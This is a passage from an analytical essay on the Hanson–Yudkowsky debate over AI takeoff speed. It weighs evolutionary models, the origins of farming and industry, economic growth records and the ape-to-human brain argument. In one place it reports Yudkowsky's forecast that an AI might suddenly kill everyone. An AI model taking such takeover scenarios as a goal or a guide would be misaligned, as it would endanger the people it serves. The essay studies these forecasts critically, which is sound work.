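where f is the fraction of bits that are good. When f is near one-half, this comes to 31 bits. The gain shrinks as the good bits become common, and the population reaches a perfect genome after about 2.5 × √G, or 250, generations. At one bit per generation, an asexual population would need about 5,000. If the genome had a million bits, sex would at first add about 310 good bits per generation, while an asexual population would still add about one.

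The example assumes that each bit's effect on fitness does not depend on the other bits, that selection removes exactly the less fit half, and that parents mate at random and mix their genomes thoroughly. It also assumes that the population is large enough that good bits do not disappear by chance.

Yudkowsky had come across a related result a year before the debate. His 2007 post *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* argued that mutation would prevent natural selection from maintaining more than about 25 megabytes of meaningful DNA in a human. He later added that a simulation that included sexual reproduction had failed to match this limit. The computer scientist Wei Dai rewrote the program and found that the amount of DNA selection could maintain scaled with the inverse square of the mutation rate, so halving the rate would quadruple the amount. Yudkowsky's original argument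 implied that it would only double. If Dai's result holds generally, the entire human genome could be meaningful.

### The dispute over MacKay's assumptions

The neuroscientist Robert Worden had argued in 1995 that evolution cannot gain information this fast, with or without sex. In Worden's version of the limit, a species whose couples have N offspring on average can gain at most about

log₂(N/2) bits per generation

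over the long run. With four offspring per couple, as in MacKay's model, that is one bit. Worden was counting information in an organism's body and behaviour. For example, a species in which half the individuals have blue eyes and half have brown gains one bit if it changes to all blue.

Worden (2022), in *A Speed Limit for Evolution*, defends this limit and calls MacKay's assumption about fitness absurd. An enzyme works only if its parts fold into the right shape, and a chain of chemical reactions works only if every enzyme in it does. Worden therefore argues that fitness is more like a product than a sum, since a single zero makes a whole product zero. He also objects that MacKay never properly defined the information he was counting.

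The second objection has some force, because a good bit in MacKay's model is not the same as a bit of optimization in Yudkowsky's sense. The first generation in the example gains 40 good bits, but about one random genome in five would do as well, so by Yudkowsky's measure the survivors have only a little over two bits. Even by that measure, though, the model exceeds Worden's limit. After ten generations the average individual has about 5,320 good bits, which a random genome would match about once in 13 billion tries. That is about 34 bits of optimization, where Worden's limit would allow ten.

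His argument about products is also weaker than it looks. If each good bit multiplies fitness by the same factor, the individuals with the most good bits are still the fittest, so the same half survives and MacKay's result does not change. The result fails when a bit that helps in one genome does harm in another. This dependence, called epistasis, is common in real organisms.

Peck and Waxman (2025), in *How can we measure the information created by natural selection?*, describe how much difference it can make. They compare two extreme cases of a standard model of evolution, for a genome of 5 million DNA letters. If no letter affects the value of any other, selection keeps going until it reaches the best possible genome, which means changing about 75% of a random starting sequence. If every letter affects the value of every other, the population soon reaches a point where any single change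 would make it worse. The expected number of improvements before it gets stuck is only

ln(3 × 5,000,000 − 1), or about 17.

Real organisms lie somewhere between these extremes, and nobody knows exactly where. MacKay's square root is therefore the result for an unusually favourable case. Peck and Waxman also show that biologists cannot settle this by counting the DNA letters that selection now protects, because in the second case selection protects all 5 million but put only about 17 of them in place.

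### Experiments on sex and population size

Experiments confirm that sex can speed up adaptation, although they do not test the square root. In *Recombination Speeds Adaptation by Reducing Competition between Beneficial Mutations*, Cooper (2007) used a loop of DNA that lets the bacterium *E. coli* pass genes to its neighbours. Gene exchange increased the rate of adaptation about three times as much when the mutation rate was high as when it was low. At a high mutation rate, several good mutations arise in different bacteria at once, and without gene exchange the descendants of those bacteria compete with each other. One mutation that appeared in six of the populations took longer to spread when the bacteria could not exchange genes.

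Peabody, Li and Kao (2017), in *Sexual recombination and increased mutation rate expedite evolution of Escherichia coli*, found that populations with both gene exchange and a raised mutation rate did better than all the others. They also identified a mating that had combined two good mutations in one fitter descendant, which is how sex is supposed to help. *Microbial Experimental Evolution*, a 2019 review, describes a further benefit of sex in yeast. Without sex, harmful mutations can spread along with a very good one in the same genome. Sex separates them, and selection then removes the harmful ones.

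The bacteria and yeast adapted in the laboratory under fairly simple conditions. *Recombination Accelerates Adaptation on a Large-Scale Empirical Fitness Landscape in HIV-1* reports a simulation that took the fitness of different sequences from data on the virus, rather than assuming, as MacKay did, that fitness is a simple sum. Recombination still sped up adaptation substantially by increasing the variety on which selection could act. MacKay's model was therefore right about the direction of the effect and its cause, even if the square root overstates its size.

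Sex may still have changed the history of life less than a comparison of sexual and asexual populations suggests, because there was already some recombination before sex evolved. As one of Yudkowsky's readers pointed out, bacteria exchange genes too. Cooper's experiment relied on one of the ways they do it.

Population size gives a second test. Yudkowsky had guessed that the speed of adaptation would rise only with the logarithm of the population, and said this could be checked in a laboratory. Population geneticists had already derived much the same rule for large asexual populations. In a small population, the speed of adaptation depends on how often good mutations appear, and doubling the population roughly doubles that rate. In a large one, many good mutations spread at once, and most lose to lineages that have collected several. Each tenfold increase in population therefore adds about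 the same amount to the speed. Experiments with asexual budding yeast at different population sizes agreed with this theory. Theorists have disagreed about whether the speed reaches a ceiling in extremely large populations.

A faster search may also end with a worse design. Handel and Rozen (2009), in *The impact of population size on the evolution of asexual microbes*, simulated bacteria that could get stuck on designs better than all similar ones but worse than some less similar ones. Large populations adapted faster but often got stuck, while smaller ones wandered more and sometimes found better designs.

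These results support the contrast Yudkowsky drew between resources and efficiency in optimization. In large asexual populations, extra resources speed up the search only a little, while a change in how the search works can speed it up much more. But the results apply to genes in populations, and a hundredfold increase in the number of farmers might not affect human invention in the same way.

### Why farming began

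Neither man mentions climate in his account of farming, though many researchers now consider it central. People had modern brains and language for tens of thousands of years without farming. Then, within several thousand years of the end of the last ice age, groups that had no contact with one another began to farm in the Middle East, China, Mexico, the Andes and elsewhere. The change in climate reached all of these groups at once, which a change in human thinking is unlikely to have done.

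In *Was Agriculture Impossible during the Pleistocene but Mandatory during the Holocene?* (2001), Peter Richerson, Robert Boyd and Robert Bettinger argued that ice-age climates were too dry and changeable for farming, and that the air contained too little carbon dioxide for crops to grow well. The economist Andrea Matranga proposed a more specific cause for the start of farming in *The Ant and the Grasshopper* (2024). After the ice age, the difference between summer and winter grew in some regions. People there settled down to store food for the lean months, and once settled, they found it worthwhile to plant crops. Matranga found that farming was more likely to begin, and to spread, in places with stronger seasons.

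Hanson's explanation still holds in part. People had to know a lot about plants before they could farm, and such knowledge accumulates slowly. But accumulation alone doesn't explain why knowledge reached the necessary level on several continents within a few thousand years, after so long without farming. Climate fits easily into Yudkowsky's terms as a change in what lies near the current design, and on that explanation the optimizer did not have to change. A reader of *Life's Story Continues* made much the same point, that evolution often speeds up only because the environment has changed and left new improvements within easy reach.

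Writing also cannot have caused farming, because people in the Middle East were growing crops more than 5,000 years before anyone there wrote. Yudkowsky's suggestion that farming led to writing fits the evidence better. Most of the earliest clay tablets from Mesopotamia are accounts of grain, animals and labour, though many record what temples and other institutions received and handed out rather than debts between traders. This pattern does not hold everywhere. China's earliest substantial surviving texts record questions put to ancestors and spirits, and the Incas ran an empire with knotted cords, which seem to have recorded mainly numbers.

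However, people may have settled in one place before they began farming, whereas Yudkowsky thought that farming made them settle. Archaeologists have found villages in the Middle East whose inhabitants lived on wild plants and animals before anyone there farmed, which fits Matranga's view that settling came first.

### Why industry began

The Industrial Revolution gives Yudkowsky a stronger case. The economic historian Joel Mokyr, who shared the 2025 Nobel prize in economics, argues that earlier craftsmen often knew that a technique worked but not why, so they had trouble improving it, and bursts of invention soon faded. In the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries, scholars and craftsmen in Europe increasingly shared what they knew. Theories helped craftsmen improve their techniques, and the new techniques gave scholars more to explain, so invention continued.

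This is close to a meta-level explanation in Yudkowsky's terms, because people had changed how they searched, though their brains had not changed. It also resembles Hanson's guess about networks of specialists. The two men's explanations of industry were less opposed than Hanson's verdict implied, because a network that spreads explanations is part of what makes science work.

Other historians think the Industrial Revolution can be explained without a change in how people thought. Robert Allen argues that inventors were responding to prices, as they might have in any century. In his account, British wages were high and British coal was cheap, so a machine that burned coal and saved labour would pay for itself in Britain before it would elsewhere.

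Morgan Kelly, Joel Mokyr and Cormac Ó Gráda compared several such explanations in *The Mechanics of the Industrial Revolution* (2023), using differences between English counties from the 1760s to the 1830s. Industry grew in counties that had started with low wages and a good supply of mechanical skill. Literacy, banks and nearness to coal explained little. This is evidence against Allen's account, at least within England, and it gives no special role to the spread of reading and writing. But a comparison between counties cannot test the effect of something they all shared. If a scientific culture had spread throughout England, it could have been essential to industry without explaining why Lancashire grew faster than Suffolk.

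The evidence therefore doesn't point to a single kind of cause. Farming seems to have begun mainly because conditions changed for people who were already capable of it. The rise of industry may have depended on a change in how people searched for knowledge, but historians disagree about this.

### A theory that fits either outcome

An observation supports a theory over its rival only if the theory made that observation more probable than the rival did. Yudkowsky's theory allows a great speedup when the optimizer changes, and also when an ordinary innovation opens up many new possibilities. It also allows the optimizer to change without leaving a trace in the fossil record. So someone who thought his account and Hanson's equally likely would have little reason to change their mind after learning what caused farming or industry.

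Hanson made this complaint in November, saying that if Yudkowsky could not connect his abstractions to the historical record, he hoped Yudkowsky had other data to support them. Yudkowsky answered that the support he needed depended on how much weight he put on the abstractions. He said that predicting the next doubling time would require a close fit to the data, but that he wanted to ask only easy questions, such as whether rabbit fossils should turn up in rocks older than the first animals.

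Hanson's explanations are also hard to test. He can say after any transition that the economy had finally become large or dense enough, and he gives no way to know the necessary size beforehand. But his forecast does not depend on them. He described it as unconditional, meaning that he extrapolated past growth rates without assuming which innovation would come next. Events could show it was wrong, for instance if the next speedup produced a doubling time of a year.

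Hanson asked why a future change in the optimizer should matter if past ones had no clear effect. Yudkowsky answered that history showed what happens without recursion, and he asked readers to imagine adding it. In his view, no past optimizer repeatedly rewrote itself, so a weak connection between past speedups and isolated changes such as sex is little evidence of what such an optimizer would do.

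The answer protects his forecast but leaves it without historical support. Sex is the best evidence that a change in the optimizer can make a search much faster. But sex sped up evolution once, and did not lead to a series of further improvements in natural selection, each making the next come sooner. A single increase to a new rate looks more like one of Hanson's transitions than like an intelligence explosion.

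Yudkowsky's forecast therefore has to rest on what he believed about feedback in an AI. He considered this an easy question too, because he thought only a narrow range of possible curves would allow a smooth takeoff. A reader objected that he could not call the range narrow without estimating how probable each curve was, and suggested that he start by presenting that analysis.

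## Can the growth record be extended to AI?

Hanson's forecast depends on the assumption that the next speedup will be about as large as earlier ones. Yudkowsky disputed that assumption from the start, and the weaknesses Hanson found in Yudkowsky's history don't support it.

### One forecast for two inventions

In a June 2008 post, Yudkowsky argued that Hanson was "drawing the wrong graph". Hanson graphed output against time, whereas Yudkowsky wanted to graph what an optimizer produces against how much optimization goes in. A graph against time works while the optimizer stays much the same, because each year then contains roughly the same amount of searching, but this stops being true once the optimizer itself improves.

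In the same post, he imagined IQ drugs and expected the economy to double about every seven years with them, but he saw no reason why a self-improving AI should be limited to doubling it every month. A forecast of monthly doubling, whichever invention comes next, will therefore be much too fast for the drugs and much too slow for AI.

Hanson replied that his estimate was unconditional. He was unsure which inventions would lead to which growth rates, and did not claim that they would all lead to the same one. An insurer can likewise estimate how long a customer will live before finding out whether the customer smokes.

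This answers the charge of inconsistency, but an unconditional forecast should cover a wide range if the possible inventions would have very different effects. Hanson's range of a week to a month excludes the seven years that Yudkowsky expected from the drugs, and anything faster than a week. Hanson could fairly say in 2008 that neither man had claimed self-improving AI would be the next big innovation. AI is now the obvious candidate, so the forecast should estimate how fast growth would be with AI in particular, just as an insurer has to revise an estimate after learning that the customer smokes.

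### Trends and their causes

Yudkowsky accepted that trends are a good guide while their causes last. One of his examples was Moore's law, by which computer chips double in power about every eighteen months. In 2008 he would not have bet against it continuing to 2015. But he thought it made no sense to extend the trend past the arrival of superintelligent AI, because human engineers had produced it by thinking at human speed. Minds a million times faster could do ten million years of thinking in the ten years that the old trend would take to make chips about a hundred times faster.

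Yudkowsky called this reasoning a weak inside view, meaning a causal picture that supports conclusions about the direction of change but not its size. A reader objected that chip designers already relied on computers, and needed more computing for each new generation just to keep the doubling time the same. The reader also said that people who followed the graph had done better than those who tried to outguess it. Yudkowsky said he didn't know how to settle the disagreement. The reader had shown that better tools don't necessarily speed up a trend if the problems also get harder, but replacing the engineers is a much larger change than improving their tools.

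In November, Hanson argued that abstractions are meant to let people compare things that differ in their details. An AI would differ from farming and industry in many ways, but he thought studies of innovation and growth had identified the ways that matter. Yudkowsky's reply, *Whence Your Abstractions?* (2008), describes two ways to predict that hemlock will kill Socrates. The first is to reason that Socrates is human and that hemlock has killed other humans. The second is to work from knowledge of how the poison stops nerves from controlling muscles, which someone could do without having seen anyone drink it. Yudkowsky wanted the second kind of prediction for AI, since nobody had seen a self-improving AI.

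Hanson answered that his categories came from growth research that economists had tested for decades, and were not an arbitrary list of events. A reader also pointed out that Yudkowsky's "optimization process" is as broad as Hanson's "singularity". Yudkowsky's term covers natural selection, engineers and AI, which differ at least as much as farming and industry do.

Yudkowsky thought such testing proved less than Hanson supposed, because several ideas can fit the same history. Moore's law might relate chip progress to time, to the money companies invest, or to the amount of thinking researchers do. These versions fit the past about equally well, but they give different forecasts if researchers start to think faster. He also noted that Hanson's model of an economy with machine workers left out workers who think faster than people. He asked how many new assumptions Hanson could add to a well-tested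 model before it became untested. Hanson said that this was a matter of degree and that confidence should fall as a model moves away from the cases that support it.

A later essay, *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, discusses how to tell when a trend applies. Its example is a 100-megaton nuclear bomb falling on New York. Nobody would use the length of past economic transitions to judge whether the bomb could kill everyone on Earth, but we can rule that trend out only because we already understand what bombs do. In reply, Hanson complained that the essay offered no other basis for estimating growth rates. Choosing a trend does require some knowledge of causes, but Yudkowsky's causal account gave no growth rate, so anyone who needed a number still had to start from the growth record.

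### Separate modes or continuous acceleration

People who rely on the record disagree about its shape. Hanson saw separate modes, each with its own steady growth rate. Others see a single acceleration, in which growth speeds up as the economy gets larger:

growth rate = s × y^B.

Here y is the size of the population or economy, s is a constant, and B measures how strongly growth depends on size. If B is 0, the growth rate is constant. If B is above 0, each doubling in size multiplies the growth rate by 2^B and divides the next doubling time by the same factor. The doubling times therefore add up to a finite total, and y reaches infinity on a definite date.

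In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a hyperbolic growth equation to two thousand years of world population estimates. The equation predicted that population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. That date has now passed, and population growth had slowed to about 1% a year by 2020.

In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer combined the equation with a mechanism in which more people have more ideas, everyone can use an idea once somebody has had it, and better technology feeds more people. According to *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman 2020), Kremer estimated B at 1.22 from population figures going back a million years.

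Roodman used estimates of world output since 10,000 BC and allowed for random shocks, such as an epidemic that delays an invention and so changes all later growth. He estimated B at 0.55. In his model, output was almost certain to become infinite eventually, most likely around 2047. He didn't take this literally, because infinite output is physically impossible, but he thought it might mean the world economy is less stable than the last two centuries suggest. Output might grow enormously, most plausibly because of AI, or collapse if growth destroys something it depends on.

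The table shows how doubling times differ between the two pictures. The second column gives rounded figures from De Long's estimates of world output, starting in the year 0. The third assumes a sharp switch from Hanson's farming mode to his industrial mode. The fourth assumes that the growth rate rises in proportion to the size of the economy, so that B is 1 and each doubling takes half as long as the one before. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* finds roughly this relationship in De Long's data.

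| Doubling | Estimated record (years) | Sharp switch between modes (years) | Continuous acceleration (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1,000 | 900 | 1,000 |
| 2nd | 600 | 900 | 500 |
| 3rd | 200 | 15 | 250 |
| 4th | 100 | 15 | 125 |
| 5th | 40 | 15 | 63 |
| 6th | 40 | 15 | 31 |
| 7th | 20 | 15 | 16 |
| 8th | 15 | 15 | 8 |
| 9th | 20 | 15 | 4 |

The record looks much more like continuous acceleration up to the seventh doubling, and like a steady mode after that. Continued acceleration would have made the economy infinite in 2000. Hanson's actual models let one mode give way to the next gradually, so they fit the middle of the series better than a sharp switch does, but they need more parameters.

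Coefficient Giving offers an explanation for both parts of the record. For most of the last 10,000 years, extra output supported extra people, who produced more ideas. This loop broke when people in richer countries began to have fewer children. Output per person in the leading economies has grown at a roughly constant rate for about 150 years.

Machines that can do human work might restore the loop. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, examine this with a model in which AI workers are part of the capital stock. Growth keeps accelerating if

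λ/φ + β > 1.

β measures how strongly output responds to capital, and λ/φ measures how strongly technology responds to research spending in the long run, after allowing for ideas becoming harder to find. If λ/φ is 0.32, a value based on US data, the condition holds only when β is above 0.68. If doubling the machines doubles output, β is 1 and the condition holds easily.

The second model assumes no technical progress, yet output still grows by more than 30% a year if the hardware for an AI worker costs $15,000 and people invest at least a fifth of what they produce. The cost estimate assumes that AI software is as efficient as the human brain.

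Erdil and Besiroglu estimate a roughly 50% chance that, by the end of the century, widespread automation will occur and growth will then exceed 30% a year. They warn against confidence in this figure because regulation or shortages of land and energy might slow growth, and because they are applying the models to untested conditions. Their argument combines the two sides of the 2008 dispute by using economists' models to reason about what happens when a cause of growth changes.

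### How good are the ancient figures?

Almost nobody counted people or output before modern times. Garfinkel's informal review, *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), found very little evidence that growth had been accelerating continuously since farming began. Kremer's figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC, for example, seemed to come from a single speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. Garfinkel thought a one-time change around the Industrial Revolution would explain the data at least as well.

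Garfinkel also fitted the growth equation to population estimates up to 1700, leaving out industrial growth. The plausible values of B ran from about −0.2 to 0.5. Zero is well inside that range, so the estimates are consistent with steady growth throughout the farming era. But he considered the data too unreliable for this result to be strong evidence either.

The AI researcher Paul Christiano replied with a rough check. Suppose the population grew fivefold between the year 0 and 1700. At the same rate, it would have grown by a factor of

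5^(10,000/1,700), or about 13,000,

over the previous 10,000 years. That is far more than anyone believes, so growth must have sped up at some point. But suppose instead that the population only doubled between the year 0 and 1500, because the estimate for the year 0 is too low. The same calculation then gives about 100-fold growth, which is much more plausible. Christiano accepted that errors this large were likely and that they removed one of the main pieces of evidence for continuous acceleration.

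He still preferred continuous acceleration because it needs fewer parameters and fits the period since 1500, for which the data are best. Garfinkel answered that even these data are poor. As late as the 1970s, estimates of China's population at the time differed by up to 15%. The one-time introduction of potatoes and maize from the Americas also helped Old World populations grow after 1500.

Garfinkel listed many differences between farming and industrial economies, including energy sources, transport, education and organized research, and thought they made two distinct modes of growth plausible. Christiano pointed out that a long list can support the opposite conclusion, because if many separate factors affect growth and change at different times, growth will speed up gradually. It will jump only if something makes them change together. Garfinkel thought these factors had changed together,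 within a few centuries, and had partly caused one another, but he admitted that historians' explanations of this were not very satisfying.

In the same discussion, Roodman objected that Garfinkel was mostly testing whether B is 1, when any value above 0 eventually leads to infinite output. But he agreed that growth may have sped up in episodes. When he fitted his own model to data up to 1700, it gave only about a 10% chance of output reaching its actual 1820 level.

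Garfinkel's critique weakens any forecast that depends on fitting a precise curve to the ancient figures, as well as Hanson's estimate of the doubling time for farming. Nobody in the exchange disputed that growth is far faster now than a thousand years ago, and the critique does not affect that finding.

### What two or three transitions can establish

Past transitions show that growth rates can change enormously. Expecting growth to stay at a few per cent a year forever means extrapolating from the last two centuries and ignoring earlier history. *A note on historical economic growth* argues that another great speedup is plausible whether past growth came in separate modes or as one continuous acceleration, though the case is somewhat weaker with separate modes.

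The size of the next speedup is much harder to infer. Suppose that the factor by which growth speeds up in each transition is an independent draw from the same unknown distribution. Before the next transition happens, it is as likely as any of the n earlier ones to be the largest or the smallest. The chance that it falls between the smallest and largest so far is therefore

(n − 1)/(n + 1).

With two past cases, farming and industry, the chance that the next speedup falls within the range of the earlier ones is one-third. With three, it is one-half. So even if AI belongs in the same category as farming and industry, the odds are two to one that its speedup will fall outside their range of 60 to 250. The calculation doesn't apply if AI belongs in a different category.

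The record is even weaker evidence of how long the change will take. Hanson (2006), in *Reality and Fantasy in Economic Revolutions*, noted that each transition had taken less time than the economy had previously needed to double, and inferred that the next would take less than fifteen years. This is only an upper limit, so it is consistent with a takeoff lasting one week.

Separate growth modes and continuous acceleration lead to similar long-run forecasts. Roodman observed that a cascade of Hanson's revolutions would also lead to a singularity. Suppose each new mode is 60 times faster than the last and lasts for ten doublings. The next mode would double output every three months and last two and a half years. The one after that would double it every day and a half and last about fifteen days. Growth would reach physical limits within about three years.

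Continuous acceleration would give more warning than a shift between separate growth modes. If growth accelerates continuously, the economy should pass through doubling times of perhaps ten, five and two years before reaching one of a few months. With separate modes, it might go from the old growth rate to the new one within a few years.

### Abrupt changes inside a smooth total

Hanson argued that growth is steady because most innovations are small compared with the world economy. For the same reason, a large change in one sector can have almost no visible effect on total growth. Suppose one sector makes up 0.1% of the economy and doubles every year, while everything else grows by 3% a year. At first the whole economy grows by 3.1%. After five years the sector is 32 times larger, but total growth is still only 5.6%. After ten years, total growth is about 45%.

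Christiano thought that sudden breaks in the world total generally arise when a small group that has been growing faster than everyone else finally becomes a large part of the whole. He thought the same could happen with an automated part of the economy. In that case, the change would be easy to see in the sector itself before it showed up in the total.

An AI might also become much more capable without producing anything for sale, in which case economic output would not reflect the change. And steady progress in ability may have sudden effects. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes a hypothetical AI whose effective IQ triples every year. Its rise from 5 to 15 leads to a paper in a minor journal, while its rise from 66 to 200 transforms society. The trend is smooth, but people who don't yet know what to measure would experience the last step as a break.

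Smooth growth in world output is good evidence that no past invention quickly multiplied that output, but much weaker evidence about whether one laboratory or system could suddenly pull ahead of the others.

### Growth in 2026

By late 2026, AI was affecting the growth figures, but nothing in them resembled a new growth mode. The government's revised estimate of 25 November showed the US economy growing at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026. Axios attributed the upward revision to consumer spending and to business investment driven by the AI build-out ("U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter", November 2026). At that rate, an economy doubles in about sixteen and a half years, close to Hanson's figure for the industrial mode. Doubling in four years would require growth of 19% a year.

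Investment counts towards output as soon as companies build data centres, whether or not the AI in them proves useful, so productivity is a better sign of whether AI is helping people produce more. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in "Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent..." (November 2026) that output per hour in nonfarm businesses grew 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, at the low end of the range for the past two years. For comparison, Roodman puts the average growth of US output per person since 1820 at 1.7% a year.

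These figures are for one country, but the world economy had not been accelerating either. World output doubled between 2000 and 2019, or grew by 3.7% a year. Under continuous acceleration with a B of 0.55 and no random shocks, an economy whose output would become infinite in 2047 would be growing by about 9% a year in 2026. Roodman's model includes shocks, so a few slow decades do not refute it, but they count against it. They also count against Hanson's preferred version of his model, in which growth should still be rising towards a doubling time of 6.3 years.

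Neither Hanson nor Yudkowsky had predicted that a new growth mode would be visible by now. According to *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, in 2008 both thought machine intelligence would probably arrive this century, but neither was confident that it would come soon. Under Hanson's projections at the time, the next transition could come as late as about 2075. He later wrote only that it would probably begin in the next few centuries and last roughly a decade.

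Yudkowsky doesn't expect a new growth mode to appear before the takeoff. Christiano's test for a gradual takeoff is whether world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. In a 2021 discussion of this test, Yudkowsky said he expected growth to stay at about 5% a year until an AI suddenly killed everyone, so that "there's never a point with 3000%/year". If he is right, there will be no warning in growth statistics, whereas on Hanson's view unusual growth should appear in them some years before the transition is complete.

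## What the step from apes to humans shows about sudden gains

Yudkowsky was forecasting a change in how well a machine thinks. He expected no warning of it in the growth statistics, because they measure an economy run by human brains that have hardly changed. For a precedent, he looked to the earlier evolution of those brains. The ancestors of humans and chimpanzees separated roughly six million years ago, when about 99% of the history of animal nervous systems had already passed. Since then, humans have walked on the Moon, while chimpanzees make simple tools from sticks and stones.

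### The inference from brain evolution

In December 2008 Yudkowsky pointed out how little had changed to produce this difference. By his figures, the human brain is about three times as large as expected for a primate of our body size, and the prefrontal cortex, which helps with planning, is about six times as large. Humans do not need a hundred times the computing power of chimpanzees, or a thousand times as many genes. Progress did not obviously slow down either, since the step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from *Homo habilis* to *Homo erectus*.

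He concluded that natural selection, working at a constant rate and without insight, had improved brains with no diminishing returns, at least up to the human level. It would then be odd if an AI that understood its own design found each improvement much harder than the last.

One reader asked whether brains had become better designed or had only grown larger. Another thought that conditions might have favoured intelligence only for a while, in which case its rapid rise would be little evidence of how hard brains are to improve.

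In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky inferred that most of the difference between ape and human intelligence lies in the brain's algorithms. He reasoned that selection can change the size of an organ quickly, so if a larger ape brain had been enough to produce human intelligence, humans would probably have evolved much sooner.

He also argued from the brain's energy use, which is about 20% of the body's total in humans. Suppose a mutation allows the brain to do the same work with 19%. If extra thinking had little value, selection would favour a smaller brain, and the saved energy would go elsewhere, for instance to the immune system. But hominid brains grew, so better algorithms must have made extra brain tissue more valuable. Economists call this pattern the Jevons paradox. When lamps become more efficient, people may buy so much more light that they spend more on lighting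 in total.

The argument indicates the direction of the effect but not its size. Yudkowsky cautioned in *New report* that the growth of hominid brains is evidence that larger brains increasingly helped their owners reproduce, but does not directly measure how intelligence scales with brain size. An AI developer cannot use that growth to work out what four times the hardware would achieve.

### Rising selection pressure

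In the 2013 report, Yudkowsky no longer assumed that selection for intelligence had been constant. The more hominids did with their brains, the more their survival depended on having better ones, so this selection probably grew stronger, perhaps much stronger. The last few million years may therefore have involved far more optimization of brains than one would expect from their length alone, and the returns on that optimization may have been falling after all.

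He answered with a standard result from genetics. In a population of N individuals, a mutation that raises fitness by a small fraction s has a probability of about 2s of spreading to everyone. If it does spread, it takes about

2 × ln(N) / s generations.

In a population of 500,000, a mutation with a 3% advantage has a 6% chance of spreading to everyone. If it does spread, it takes about 875 generations, or 22,000 years at 25 years per generation. With a 0.3% advantage, the chance falls to 0.6% and the time rises to about 219,000 years. Yudkowsky argued that if the benefit of each mutation had fallen steeply, brains would have almost stopped evolving.

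This rules out a very steep decline but not a moderate one. Even at 0.3%, about 27 mutations could have spread one after another since the split from chimpanzees, and many more could have spread at the same time. The formula also measures reproductive success rather than intelligence, and Yudkowsky acknowledged that differences in the two can differ in size. If everyone wants the cleverest available mate, being slightly cleverer can lead to many more offspring.

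He also argued that if each improvement had been harder than the last, other species should have almost caught up with humans. Millions of species are poisonous, for example, and none has poisons good enough to dominate the rest. But humans did have close rivals until recently. Neanderthals had brains as large as ours and disappeared only about 40,000 years ago.

### Christiano's reply

In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) argued that AI would probably have large effects on the world before anyone built an extremely powerful system, because it is easier to build a slightly worse version first. The sudden success of humans looks like a counterexample, but Christiano argued that chimpanzees "are nearly useless because they aren't optimized to be useful". Natural selection favors traits that increase reproduction, and a chimpanzee with a slight talent for technology would not necessarily have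 had more offspring. Evolution had therefore not been steadily selecting for technological ability before humans appeared.

On this view, a process gradually improves the property it selects for, while other properties can change abruptly. AI developers select for usefulness at every stage, so usefulness should improve gradually. The AI counterpart of a chimpanzee would then be a product that already does a lot of valuable work.

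On a graph that covers the whole history of brains, human ability shoots up at the very end. But if selection for general intelligence began only recently, a graph that starts at that point might show a steady climb.

*Continuing the takeoffs debate* splits Christiano's reply into two claims: that human progress would have been much less abrupt if evolution had selected for cultural ability all along, and that people will continually select AIs for whatever makes them more capable. To test the first claim, the essay considers whether some simple change would make chimpanzees much better at accumulating culture. If so, evolution missed it for a long time because it brought no immediate reproductive benefit. AI would jump ahead in the same way only if developers also overlooked a simple change, and they have much more reason to look for one.

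### The 2021 exchange

Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) argued about this reply online. Yudkowsky thought it made no difference what evolution had been selecting for. Brains that evolved to chip handaxes and outwit other humans could also design nuclear plants, once people had accumulated enough knowledge. A modest change to an ape brain had therefore produced competence in a huge range of tasks that no ancestor had faced. He took this to show that some small changes in the design of a mind bring very large gains in ability, and he thought AI developers could come across such a change too.

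He estimated that chimpanzees have at least 95% of the human brain's technology but less than 10% of its effect on the world. He gave similar examples from business, pointing out that nobody had launched a currency a year before Bitcoin with 95% of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions. He thought Christiano was assuming that progress is normally smooth and then finding reasons to set aside the exceptions.

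Yudkowsky conceded that AI was following a somewhat different path. Unlike any animal, the language model GPT-3 had broad but shallow abilities, and he thought it very plausible that AI would first become general while still weaker than a human. He doubted that such a system would have years to transform the economy before a much stronger one arrived.

Christiano replied that one process overtakes another at about the point where their speeds are equal. Culture should have overtaken genetic evolution when it was roughly as fast, and AI should overtake human researchers in the same way. Before an AI can improve itself enormously in a day, there should be one that takes a month to do it, and that earlier system would already have changed the world. Yudkowsky asked when hominid thought had been as fast as evolution, because he didn't think anyone could measure the two on a common scale.

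They then looked for a bet about Codex, a programming model that OpenAI had just released. Christiano expected its annual revenue to start below $10 million and then double about every year. Yudkowsky said he would have no right to be very surprised if the technology stagnated for five years, or if it made a massive leap within two.

Christiano also predicted that coding assistants would improve gradually and greatly speed up programming well before any takeoff. This has happened. People paid for weaker assistants for years before Claude came to write most of Anthropic's new code. But Yudkowsky's forecast also allowed for useful intermediate systems, so their arrival is weak evidence about whether some later system will get far ahead of the rest, as humans did.

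### Learning from others

Both men mostly compared individual brains. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015) that people owe their success largely to what earlier generations learned. In 1861, for example, the explorers Robert Burke and William Wills ran short of food in the Australian interior, where the Yandruwandha people lived well. The explorers had the same kind of brain as the Yandruwandha but lacked their knowledge. They ate nardoo, a local fern, but apparently did not prepare it as the Yandruwandha did, and they wasted away despite having plenty of it. John King, a third member of the party, survived because the Yandruwandha took him in.

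In *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (2004), Henrich modelled how a group's knowledge grows or decays. In each generation, N people try to copy the group's most skilled member. Most of them do worse than their model, typically by an amount α, but a few do better through luck or insight. If β measures how much the results vary, average skill changes in each generation by

β × (ln N + 0.58) − α.

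In a group of 1,000 people, the first term is about 7.5β. If copying typically loses 8β, the group becomes less skilled every generation, and any complicated technique eventually disappears. If it loses 7β, skill accumulates. Reducing copying losses by one-eighth is therefore enough for a species to accumulate skill instead of losing it, even if its members are hardly any cleverer.

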